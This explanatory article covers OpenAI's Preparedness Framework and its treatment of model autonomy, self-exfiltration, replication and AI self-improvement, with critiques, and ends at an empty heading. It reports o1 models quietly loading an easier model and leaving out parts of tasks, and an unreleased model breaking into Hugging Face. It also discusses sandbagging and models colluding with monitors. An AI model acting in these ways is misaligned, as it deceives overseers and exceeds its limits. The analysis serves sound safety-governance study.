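# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on model autonomy and AI self-improvement

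## What the Preparedness Framework is and why it covers AI that does AI research

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its AI models and what it must do when a model has one. OpenAI has published two versions. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (the 2023 framework) is dated 18 December 2023. *Preparedness Framework* (the 2025 framework) replaced it on 15 April 2025 and was still in force in early December 2026.

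Several AI companies have policies like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, usually called frontier safety frameworks. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models. In each framework, the developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, devises tests to detect it, and states in advance what it will do if the ability appears. It may tighten security, delay release or, in the extreme case, stop development. Other organisations published such policies before OpenAI, which credited their "Responsible Scaling Policies" in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI noted that some of its procedures parallel Anthropic's and that a framework from Meta had informed its criteria.

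The 2025 rules on biological weapons show how this works. OpenAI starts from a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to harm. In this case, terrorists without much expertise make a known weapon with a model's help. OpenAI then sets a threshold, which a model crosses if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with a basic technical background, beyond what that person could get from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and also check whether the model can use tools, for instance to order materials online. If OpenAI concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must keep the model under strict security, and it must have safeguards against misuse in place before anyone outside the company gets access.

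A company has two reasons to commit in advance rather than judge each model as it comes. The first is that by the time a dangerous model exists, its developer has paid for it and has customers waiting, so it may be tempted to accept too much danger. OpenAI touched on this in 2023, when it planned yearly safety drills to test the organisation against "the pressures of our business or our culture" (in 2025 it gave the drills a lower priority). The second reason is that hardening security takes time, so a company needs to know well ahead which abilities will call for it.

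The drawback of committing early is that the developer has to set its risk thresholds before anyone has seen a model close to reaching them. OpenAI called its 2023 risk levels "speculative" and said it would keep refining them. Because OpenAI writes the Preparedness Framework itself, it can also change it, and much of the argument about the framework concerns how OpenAI has used that freedom.

Both versions distinguish deployment, which means releasing a model for use, from development, which means the work that makes a model more capable, such as further training. Most of OpenAI's obligations apply at deployment. The most demanding ones, which are tied to the most dangerous level of ability, apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

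### Why AI research is on the list

The 2023 list of dangerous abilities had four entries: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Model autonomy was a broad category that covered a model's ability to act, survive and copy itself without human direction, and it also included AI research. The 2025 list has three entries: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI uses the last term to mean an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

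Unlike pathogens and cyberattacks, a model that writes good training code doesn't hurt anyone directly. OpenAI's reason for covering AI research in 2023 was that a model able to do it entirely on its own could set off an intelligence explosion. OpenAI defined this as a cycle in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself, resulting in "a runaway process of self-improvement". It added that a concentrated burst of such gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them".

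Whether such a cycle runs away depends on how long each round takes compared with the last. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The second round ends after eighteen months, the third after twenty-one, and any number of rounds will finish within two years. Suppose instead that each advance makes the system better at research but makes the next advance harder to find by the same amount. Every round then takes a year, and progress stays steady. OpenAI did not argue for either case. It wrote that a runaway cycle "could" happen and gave no probability. In discussing a model one level below full research autonomy, it also acknowledged that improvements might be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and that models are still limited by computing power.

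In 2025 OpenAI dropped the phrase "intelligence explosion" and justified the category by a more modest concern. OpenAI wrote that if AI research sped up greatly, new abilities and risks could emerge so fast that its "current oversight practices are insufficient" to identify and deal with them. It included the loss of human control over the AI system itself among those risks.

This argument is easier to defend than the one from 2023 because it depends only on research moving faster than the people who check it, not on an intelligence explosion. For example, OpenAI has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. If research ran at five times its former speed, a yearly review would follow five years' worth of progress at the old rate.

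OpenAI has since argued that oversight can speed up too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and that this would let its safeguards grow along with the models' abilities. That may be right, but people would then have to trust the models doing the security work, and establish that trust at the same hurried pace.

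On either version of the argument, the danger is indirect. A model that speeds up research may bring forward the day when a later model can design a pathogen or break into a power grid, and people may get less warning. The danger can also arise without any release, because a model that is good at AI research is most useful inside an AI company. A policy that took effect only at public release would therefore come too late. This is why it matters that the 2025 framework covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially extend what its models can do.

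OpenAI hopes to achieve AI self-improvement and is setting conditions on it, which is different from trying to keep models from helping terrorists. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the 2025 version, the company wrote that some of AI's most transformative benefits will come from science, engineering and research, and it expressly included benefits from the abilities it lists as dangerous. On this view, self-improvement would unlock helpful capabilities sooner.

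### How much harm counts

The framework leaves most of the harms that people associate with chatbots to other policies. In 2023 OpenAI limited it to "catastrophic risk", which the company defined as any risk that might do "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage to the economy, or might kill or severely harm "many individuals". In 2025 OpenAI changed the term to "severe harm", which it defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Either kind of harm is enough under both definitions, so a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost three hundred billion dollars would count.

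The 2025 definition kept the same sum of money but changed the human toll from "many" to "thousands." The new wording is easier to apply and probably sets a higher bar, since "many" could have meant fifty. OpenAI said it set the bar high deliberately, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work also addresses lesser harms. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it judged that the risks did not fit the criteria, and it now handles them through other policies. The 2023 definition expressly included existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future. The 2025 definition does not mention it, although a disaster on that scale would still meet the new threshold.

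Neither definition fits self-improvement very well. For the most dangerous level of biological ability, OpenAI can write that the outcome might be millions of deaths. For the same level of self-improvement, it writes about the pace of research and human control, and gives no number of victims or sum of money. This is because the danger is indirect, and any deaths would come through some other ability or from a system that people no longer controlled. Without such figures, it is harder than in biology for OpenAI to decide when safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm far enough.

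### Who takes part

Everyone with a formal role in these decisions works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team runs tests, forecasts risks and reports what it finds. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board of directors oversees Leadership and can reverse its decisions. In the 2025 version, OpenAI assigned oversight to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

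The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

### From the first version to the ratings of 2026

For most of its existence, the framework dealt with models that OpenAI considered too weak to cause severe harm. In April 2025, the company wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, but that this would soon change. Over the following year and a half, the framework's two upper capability levels, High and the more dangerous Critical, became relevant in practice.

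- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the 2023 framework, with model autonomy among its four categories.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI publishes the 2025 framework, in which AI self-improvement becomes a category of its own.
- 7 August 2026: In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announces that it cannot rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model it has not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI will slow Astra's development until it has the right safeguards.
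- 18 August 2026: OpenAI writes that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework, citing Astra and a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI concludes that Astra does meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It is the first model to which the company gives that rating in any category.
- 17 November 2026: OpenAI publishes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on two new models. It rates one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for AI self-improvement, a first for a model that it has released to the public.

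OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" at the High level, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026). This claim doesn't cover models that OpenAI may have used only inside the company, where an ability to do AI research would matter first.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published the new framework it spoke of in August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the plan as a rewrite, but OpenAI gave no date and said little about the contents except that the framework would bring together its newer safeguards across training and deployment. A separate document from May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how OpenAI's practices correspond to Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness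 Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, it linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical abilities and that it expected to update the policy again before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update, so OpenAI had to handle the model under the 2025 framework.

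## The model autonomy category of 2023

The model autonomy category of the 2023 framework covered two risks, misuse and loss of human control. OpenAI wrote that autonomy lets people run large-scale harmful operations that adapt to changing conditions and evade attempts to shut them down. It also called autonomy a prerequisite for self-improvement, acquiring resources, and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers.

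OpenAI rated risk in this category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. It could release a model only if the risk was Medium or lower after safety measures, and could continue developing one only if that risk was High or lower.

### The four levels

A model is rated Low if it can take "discrete actions" when explicitly told to, such as sending a single email. OpenAI worries little about this level because the model only does single-step tasks for a person, where the step is generally clear and the outcome easy to understand. Low is the lowest level, so even a very weak model gets this rating.

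A model reaches Medium if it can reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources. OpenAI's examples are starting up a server rented from Amazon and completing a job on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. A model also reaches Medium if it can complete well-specified coding tasks on a small or artificial codebase with basic scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI reasoned that solving such coding tasks takes a strong understanding of programming and a moderate ability to cope with real-world errors. It gave no separate reason for putting the ability to earn money and rent servers at the same level.

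The High level concerns only AI research. The model must be able to carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a codebase that a company actually uses, and the work must be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example is a pull request (a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before accepting) that trains a new model on highly diverse data to make it better at editing code. OpenAI reasoned that a model capable of this would speed up AI research immediately and would show that it can keep track of a large body of material and adapt to it. OpenAI did not call this Critical because the model would not yet have shown that it can organise a series of improvements over time.

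A model is Critical if it can support and copy itself in the outside world, break out of its developer's computers, or do AI research with no human help.

This leaves a gap in the scale. A model that was steadily getting better at earning money and renting servers would stay at Medium, which OpenAI allowed itself to release, until it could survive and replicate unaided, when it would jump straight to Critical. A model that was getting better at breaking out of a computer system would make the same jump, although OpenAI might notice the danger under cybersecurity, since breaking out is largely hacking. High works as a warning stage only for AI research. OpenAI promised to act on forecasts as well as test results, which would help, but forecasting is harder when the scale has no step between the harmless form of an ability and the worst one.

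### Three ways to be Critical

OpenAI joined the three Critical abilities with "or", so any one of them was enough for a Critical rating. The three are quite different, and a model could plausibly have one long before the others.

*Surviving and replicating.* The model must be able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. A person may set the goal but not specify the methods. Profit matters because it can pay for more copies. Suppose one copy of a model costs $100 to set up and $50 a day to run. If it earns $40 a day, it will shut down when its money runs out. If it earns $60, it can pay for a second copy after ten days, and both copies can then do the same. As long as there is enough work for all of them, their number doubles every ten days, reaching about a thousand after a hundred days.

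*Breaking out.* The model must be able to "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security". To do this, it would have to copy its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. This is the only one of the three abilities that depends on the company's security as well as on the model. The same model could be Critical at a company with careless security and fall short of Critical after the company tightened it. That seems right as a measure of danger, but it means that OpenAI could not rate a model just once, because a new weakness in its own systems could change the rating.

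OpenAI's rationale for both abilities was that people would find such a model very difficult to control. It might adapt to attempts to shut it down, and it could probably make unified plans across very different kinds of work, from typing commands on a server to hiring freelancers.

The model must be able to conduct AI research "fully autonomously", and OpenAI's example is finding and validating a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. If a training run takes 100 days on 10,000 chips, a twofold gain in efficiency would let the same chips train a model of the same quality in 50 days. The company could also use the full 100 days to train a model that would previously have taken 200. Such gains multiply, so three in a row would cut the original run to an eighth of its length, or 12.5 days.

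After finding the improvement, the model also has to validate it, because many ideas look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Validation means training models with and without the change to show that the benefit is real, and someone has to give the model the chips to do this.

This ability is Critical because the model could keep finding efficiency gains without human help. A single twofold gain is large, but human researchers find efficiency gains too, and halving a company's training costs does not start a runaway process. OpenAI feared an intelligence explosion at this level, but its example does not specify a speed. A model that found one twofold gain after three years of unaided work would seem to qualify, as would a model that found one every week, though only the second would be likely to improve too quickly for the people monitoring it to keep up.

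### Example tests without real results

To show how it would measure autonomy, OpenAI included a sample scorecard with five tests. The scorecard rated an imaginary model Medium before safety measures and Low after them.

- Server purchase: the model tries to buy additional server space. In the sample it succeeds with extensive scaffolding, and fails once safety measures are in place.
- Freelance job: the model tries to find and complete jobs on Fiverr. It cannot do so alone but completes some with help, and none after safety measures.
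- Reward hacking: the model gets a chance to score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It never manages to.
- Research engineering: the model attempts long research tasks, such as finding efficiency gains in training or fixing bugs that have made a model worse. It completes none.
- Weights escape: the model tries to get through the defences around its own weights, for example by way of a flaw in the software that runs it. It gets through no important layer.

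OpenAI stated that all the specifics in the sample, including these outcomes, were illustrative and did not come from real evaluations. It wrote "X%" for the success rates at buying servers and doing freelance jobs before safety measures, and 0% for the other three tests, so the zeros are not evidence about any model that existed in 2023.

The tests also match the levels only loosely. Buying servers and doing freelance jobs correspond to Medium, and exfiltrating model weights corresponds to one of the Critical abilities. Research engineering could indicate High or Critical, since finding efficiency gains is OpenAI's own example of Critical research. Reward hacking appears in none of the four definitions, and no test covers survival and replication as a whole. More importantly, OpenAI set no pass marks, so a reader could not have worked out a rating from the scores.

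### The ratings OpenAI gave

OpenAI published its real ratings in its models' system cards. The models below all date from when the 2023 framework was in force. The last column gives each model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI changed its test setup several times, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

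| Date | Model | Autonomy rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low | 19% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Low | 41% |
| December 2024 | o1 | Low | 41% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | 61% with newer tools, 39% with the older setup |
| February 2025 | deep research | Medium | 68% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Low | 38% |

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* gives strong evidence for rating the model Low on autonomy. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on tasks that a self-replicating system would need to do, such as loading an open language model onto a rented machine and making it available to other programs. GPT-4o failed in all 100 trials. It could create login keys and get into the machines, but then it often spent a long time trying to fix simple mistakes by trial and error. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran its own 86 tasks and found no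 significant increase in such abilities over GPT-4.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 gave the same rating to o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which were better at machine-learning problems. The December 2024 *o1 System Card*, which covered the full o1 model, included tasks such as opening an account with a cloud provider and starting a machine with a powerful AI chip. The o1 models still could not complete the main tasks, but the automatic grader sometimes marked them as successful, so its scores alone overstated their ability. When OpenAI's staff read through every apparent success, they found that the models had left out major parts without mentioning it. In several runs, the model had been asked to load a particular language model and had quietly loaded an easier one.

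OpenAI (2025) gave o3-mini the first Medium rating for model autonomy in the model's system card, published on 31 January 2025. OpenAI cited SWE-bench Verified as evidence that the model could competently complete well-specified coding tasks, so o3-mini qualified under the coding half of the definition. It could not consistently complete tasks that involved acquiring resources.

The score behind this rating depended heavily on the setup. A slightly different version of o3-mini solved 61% of the problems with new internal tools for editing and debugging files. With the older setup that OpenAI used for its other models, o3-mini solved 39%, while o1, which OpenAI had rated Low, solved 48%. The older setup alone would have given OpenAI little reason to rate o3-mini above o1. The definition of Medium allows for scaffolding, so OpenAI was right to count the better score. But the comparison suggests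 that o1 might have done much better with similar tools, and OpenAI warned that its results were lower bounds on the models' abilities.

OpenAI's evidence that o3-mini was below High is weaker than it looks. In the most relevant test, models had to reproduce pull requests written by OpenAI staff, and o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model had misunderstood how to call its tools, since it kept trying to use one that did not exist. If so, the score shows little about research ability. Other results did support the rating. In a test based on machine-learning competitions, o3-mini won medals considerably less often than o1-preview.

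OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* followed in February. The model, which searches the web and writes long reports, reproduced staff pull requests better than any earlier model, scoring 30 percentage points above o1. OpenAI rated it Medium, explaining that it still performed "poorly" on tests of real-world research. It had used almost the same words for o3-mini, whose results were very different. Both ratings may well have been correct, but without a pass mark outsiders could not tell how close deep research was to High.

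Later that month, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* returned to a rating of Low for model autonomy. GPT-4.5 scored 40% on the tasks about acquiring resources, 38 points below deep research, and also scored far lower on software problems. OpenAI rated each model on its own abilities, so a newer model could get a lower rating than an older one.

No model in these system cards was rated above Medium for autonomy. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) was the first to use the 2025 framework, which has no Medium level and no category called model autonomy.

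### Whether the upper levels were too high

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, published on 21 December 2023, three days after the framework itself, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that both upper levels for autonomy were set too high. He also wrote that the framework had exceeded his expectations, and that he was glad to be arguing now about where to draw the lines rather than whether to have any.

Mowshowitz's main objection was that a model at Critical is already an emergency. If a model can survive and make a profit without instructions, it may be able to spread without limit, and it may be impossible to stop once it is loose. If it can get past OpenAI's security, it may already have escaped by the time a test reveals this. If it can do AI research fully autonomously, it can probably improve itself repeatedly. Mowshowitz therefore wanted OpenAI to weaken all three definitions substantially,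 so that less capable models would count as Critical. He also thought that a company that stops development only when a model reaches Critical has already built a Critical model, which is dangerous to have at all.

He would have halted development at High, at least until researchers knew much more about controlling very capable AI. He thought a model at that level was on the edge of self-improvement, and he doubted that much time would pass between High and Critical. If he is right about that, a company that waits for High to start preparing for Critical may not finish in time.

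Mowshowitz also argued that no small team, however skilled, can get as much out of a model as the public will after release. He was mostly comfortable with releasing a model that was exactly at Medium, but not one that had merely failed to reach High in OpenAI's own tests. The o3-mini results partly support him, since a change of tools moved the score by 22 points, more than the gap between many models with different ratings.

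He guessed that GPT-4 was close to Medium for autonomy and would reach it through coding before it could reliably acquire resources. GPT-4 never received a Medium rating, but the first OpenAI model that did, thirteen months later, received it through coding.

OpenAI's caveat that its levels were speculative and would be refined partly answers all this. Even favourable readers treated the document as a draft. In the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI*, Stein-Perlman (2023) called the framework's publication a good day for AI safety and expected to like the finished version, but thought it too early to celebrate.

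Admitting that the levels are uncertain does not show that they are sensible, however. If OpenAI sets a threshold too low, it delays a safe model but can raise the threshold once it has learned more. If the threshold for escape is too high, OpenAI may discover the mistake only after a model has escaped, when it is too late for a revision to help. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to start with low thresholds, which is close to what Mowshowitz wanted. But if the thresholds had been so low that a company had to stop for every model that could write decent code, it would soon have dropped the policy or rewritten it to avoid stopping.

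His case is stronger for survival and escape, where the scale went straight from Medium to Critical, than for AI research, where High gave OpenAI at least one earlier point at which to act. How much that helps depends on how quickly a model would pass from High to Critical. The ratings of 2024 and early 2025 don't show whether he is right, because no model came near enough to test his case.

OpenAI published the refinement it had promised in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved autonomous replication to a list of abilities that the company studies but that have no thresholds of their own. Mowshowitz had asked for a different change on survival and replication.

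## How the 2025 version divided model autonomy

In April 2025 OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means that OpenAI sets capability thresholds for it and tests for it in every model or deployment the framework covers. The other two parts, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation, became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The same revision also moved nuclear and radiological threats to the Research Categories, dropped persuasion from the framework, and added two Research Categories, one for models that underperform in tests and one for models that work against their safeguards.

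All three parts were existing concerns, but since April 2025 only self-improvement has had its own thresholds that can require OpenAI to hold back a release or stop development.

### Where the three routes to Critical went

| Route to Critical in 2023 | Place in the 2025 framework | Can it still make a model Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Survive and replicate profitably in the outside world | Autonomous replication and adaptation, a Research Category | No |
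| Self-exfiltrate under current security | No category of its own; partly under cybersecurity | Only if the model also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| Do AI research fully autonomously | AI self-improvement, a Tracked Category | Yes, under a rewritten threshold |

The table omits long-range autonomy because it never qualified a model for the Critical level. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause one of the harms it associates with the High level, such as a cyberattack. The model must also be able to deceive people when the plan requires it. In the 2023 version, a model that could chain varied actions together and acquire resources received only a Medium rating.

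OpenAI doesn't use the term "self-exfiltration" in the 2025 framework, and the closest passages are about cybersecurity. At the High level, OpenAI warns that a model with long-range autonomy that can bypass monitoring or sandboxing (isolating a program from the systems around it) could compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the systems that a model might hack. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concluded that the old self-exfiltration rule still applies under cybersecurity.

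That holds for a model that is outstanding at hacking in general. But a model needs only one way out to escape, whereas the Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires either working exploits for many well-defended systems or novel attacks on hardened targets. A model that knew OpenAI's internal code well and found one insecure setting might copy out its own weights without being capable of either. That model would have been Critical under the 2023 version but might be High or lower under the 2025 version.

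In August 2026, Constantin reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Escaping a test environment is easier for a model than stealing its own weights, but it requires some of the same skills.

### Five criteria for a Tracked Category

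OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little expertise. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as a baseline.
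5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI explained why it split model autonomy, but it did not publish a verdict on each criterion for each part. It separated self-improvement because this presents "a distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". The risk is that AI capabilities accelerate in a way that is hard to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. This explanation addresses every criterion except measurability, though it calls the risk only "potentially" irremediable.

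OpenAI's only comment on measurement was that its tests for self-improvement are distinct from those for the other two parts. That is a good reason to have separate categories. o3-mini had reached Medium through coding while failing to acquire resources consistently, and a single autonomy rating hid that difference. But the second criterion requires more than distinct tests. OpenAI can test fairly directly whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, whereas a test of self-improvement measures research skill, which leads to severe harm only indirectly.

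Autonomous replication fits some of the criteria well. It is net new because computer worms copied themselves long before 2021 but could not earn money for their own servers or make new plans when someone tried to stop them. There is also a strong case that it is irremediable, because OpenAI expected such a model to be hard to control. On severity, OpenAI included severe harm in its 2025 definition of the capability.

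The remaining criteria are plausibility and measurability, and OpenAI's stated objection is mainly about plausibility. It wrote that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature" for a Tracked Category, though both capabilities might qualify later.

OpenAI has a point, because a model does not kill anyone just by copying itself. OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The model must do this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". On a plain reading, that excludes engineered pathogens and advanced hacking, and leaves crimes such as fraud and extortion. A million copies would each have to steal $200,000 to do $200 billion of damage. That could happen, but the path to severe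 harm is less definite than it is for a terrorist with a known virus.

The meaning of that clause is uncertain, however. Mowshowitz first took it to mean that a model using such abilities to replicate would not count. He wrote that he had since been assured OpenAI did not mean this, but he did not say what it did mean.

Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for keeping replication off the tracked list. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on the steps of self-replication in 2024, and Mowshowitz cited RepliBench, a new benchmark for autonomous replication, as evidence that models were already close to having the ability. Such tests can't easily show whether the copies would survive determined efforts to shut them down, and a company can't safely release a model to find out.

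### What OpenAI does about a Research Category

OpenAI gives two reasons for making a capability a Research Category. It may need more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, as with replication, or it may cause no direct harm but weaken the safeguards against other risks. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for each category and to publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". It also reviews the research periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers whether the evidence justifies recommending a change to OpenAI's practices or to the framework.

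OpenAI does not promise to rate every new model in these areas. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that neither reached High in any of the three Tracked Categories. Under the 2023 framework, they would also have received an autonomy rating that took replication into account.

For each Research Category OpenAI lists a "potential response":

- Long-range autonomy: if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI will "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report". Misalignment here means that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI adds that it will decide how this category should affect deployment as the category matures.
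- Sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use: "Adopt elicitation approach that overcomes sandbagging, or use a conservative upper bound". Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: "Convert Autonomous Replication and Adaptation to a Tracked Category".
- Undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that monitor it, or planting flaws in safety code: if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI will "require the Safeguards case to be robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity".

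For nuclear and radiological threats, OpenAI would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

The responses for long-range autonomy and for undermining safeguards depend on the model's rating in another area. Astra met this condition for both when OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. A model that scored below High in all three Tracked Categories would not meet it, no matter how long it could work alone or how skilfully it deceived its overseers.

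OpenAI accepts several arguments that a possibly misaligned model is safe. One is that the model can't carry out harmful tasks by itself, and OpenAI would also use tests of long-range autonomy as evidence for this. If the model scores poorly on them, OpenAI might therefore not have to show that it is well aligned. The link between long-range autonomy and the safeguards that OpenAI must apply came into dispute in early 2026.

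The response for replication is different because it changes the policy and does nothing about the model. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the trigger would be a model that can replicate, a better threat model, or both.

### A model that replicates but can't do AI research

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that can find freelance work online, rent servers with its earnings and start new copies of itself, all with minimal instruction. It is poor at AI research and unremarkable at biology and hacking.

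Under the 2023 framework, this model would have been rated Critical, because the ability to survive and replicate was enough for that rating. OpenAI could not have released it or made it more capable until safety measures had lowered the risk. It would also have needed tighter security and "dependable evidence" that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone told it to.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests for the three Tracked Categories. Each category has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI set in advance as a warning sign. If a model falls short of the threshold in every category, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and "recommend no further action". The conditional responses for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards then don't apply, because the model has no High rating.

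OpenAI's only remaining option is its listed response for replication, which is to make it a Tracked Category. The SAG would review the proposal and OpenAI Leadership would decide. OpenAI would then need to define thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. It has a fast-track procedure for risks that develop quickly. While it amends the policy, OpenAI may hold the model back, but the 2025 text does not require it to delay the release, add safeguards or stop development.

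Under the 2025 version, the classification of a self-replicating model depends on how it gets its resources. If it gets server space by breaking into other people's computers, it may well reach High for cybersecurity, and OpenAI would then need strict security and safeguards against misuse before release. If it gets server space only through legal work, it may not count as capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, because OpenAI included illegal activity and severe harm in the definition. The 2023 wording had no such condition, so a model that kept doubling its number of copies would have been Critical even if it had broken no laws and harmed no one.

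The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 fills some of this gap. It treats loss of control as a separate risk category, defined as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and approval for further development also depends on that level.

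It is unclear how much this would help with the freelancing model. OpenAI sorts loss-of-control abilities into three tiers and lists the ability to acquire resources "against active countermeasures" as an example only in the third. A model at that tier also outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and can escape human control without reliable detection. A model that could stay solvent but was otherwise mediocre would not fit that description. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement.

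### Praise and criticism of the split

The 2025 version put less emphasis on autonomous replication, an ability that had previously been grounds for halting development. Early press coverage gave the impression that OpenAI had just begun to watch for it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) listed replication among several new categories. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), in Fortune, reported that several experts had praised a stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication and safeguard evasion. The praise is fair for safeguard evasion, which had no category of its own in 2023, but not for replication.

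OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the framework's purpose is "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it is only part of OpenAI's safety work. She described the signs that models might behave differently in tests or hide their abilities as "very much early glimmers." That explains why OpenAI would study sandbagging before setting thresholds for it, but it is a less convincing explanation for replication, which already had a threshold.

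In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that adding Research Categories "seems good", but worried that models would undermine their safeguards in ways that might be hard to notice. Detection matters because OpenAI starts responding to such behaviour only after someone discovers it.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, made a broader criticism, telling Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems were approaching them. She was speaking about the framework in general, but her concern fits the timing of the change on replication. In February 2025, two months before the change, OpenAI's deep research model had scored 78% on tasks about acquiring resources. That is well short of surviving unaided, but scores on this component of replication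 were rising when OpenAI moved the risk off the tracked list.

Mowshowitz agreed that the parts of model autonomy are distinct threats but strongly disliked moving two of them to the Research Categories. He thought it clearly untrue that they were too immature to track. He also rejected the principle behind the decision, arguing that a company that defends only against dangers it can lay out in detail will fail against a system that can find ways to cause harm its developers did not think of. By that reasoning, the plausibility criterion works worst for the most capable models.

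He wanted OpenAI to restore the 2023 wording on replication as a Critical threshold. He also wanted a High threshold for models that can replicate when told how, which would have filled the gap the 2023 scale left between Medium and Critical. Where OpenAI had no good test, he wanted it to make a qualitative judgement and treat any suspected High or Critical ability as at least High.

The weakness of that proposal is that OpenAI would be judging its own product, and a vague threshold would make it easier to reach a convenient conclusion. Yet OpenAI has since used a similar method. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it wrote that it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI could do the same for replication, but it would first have to write a threshold.

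## The High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement

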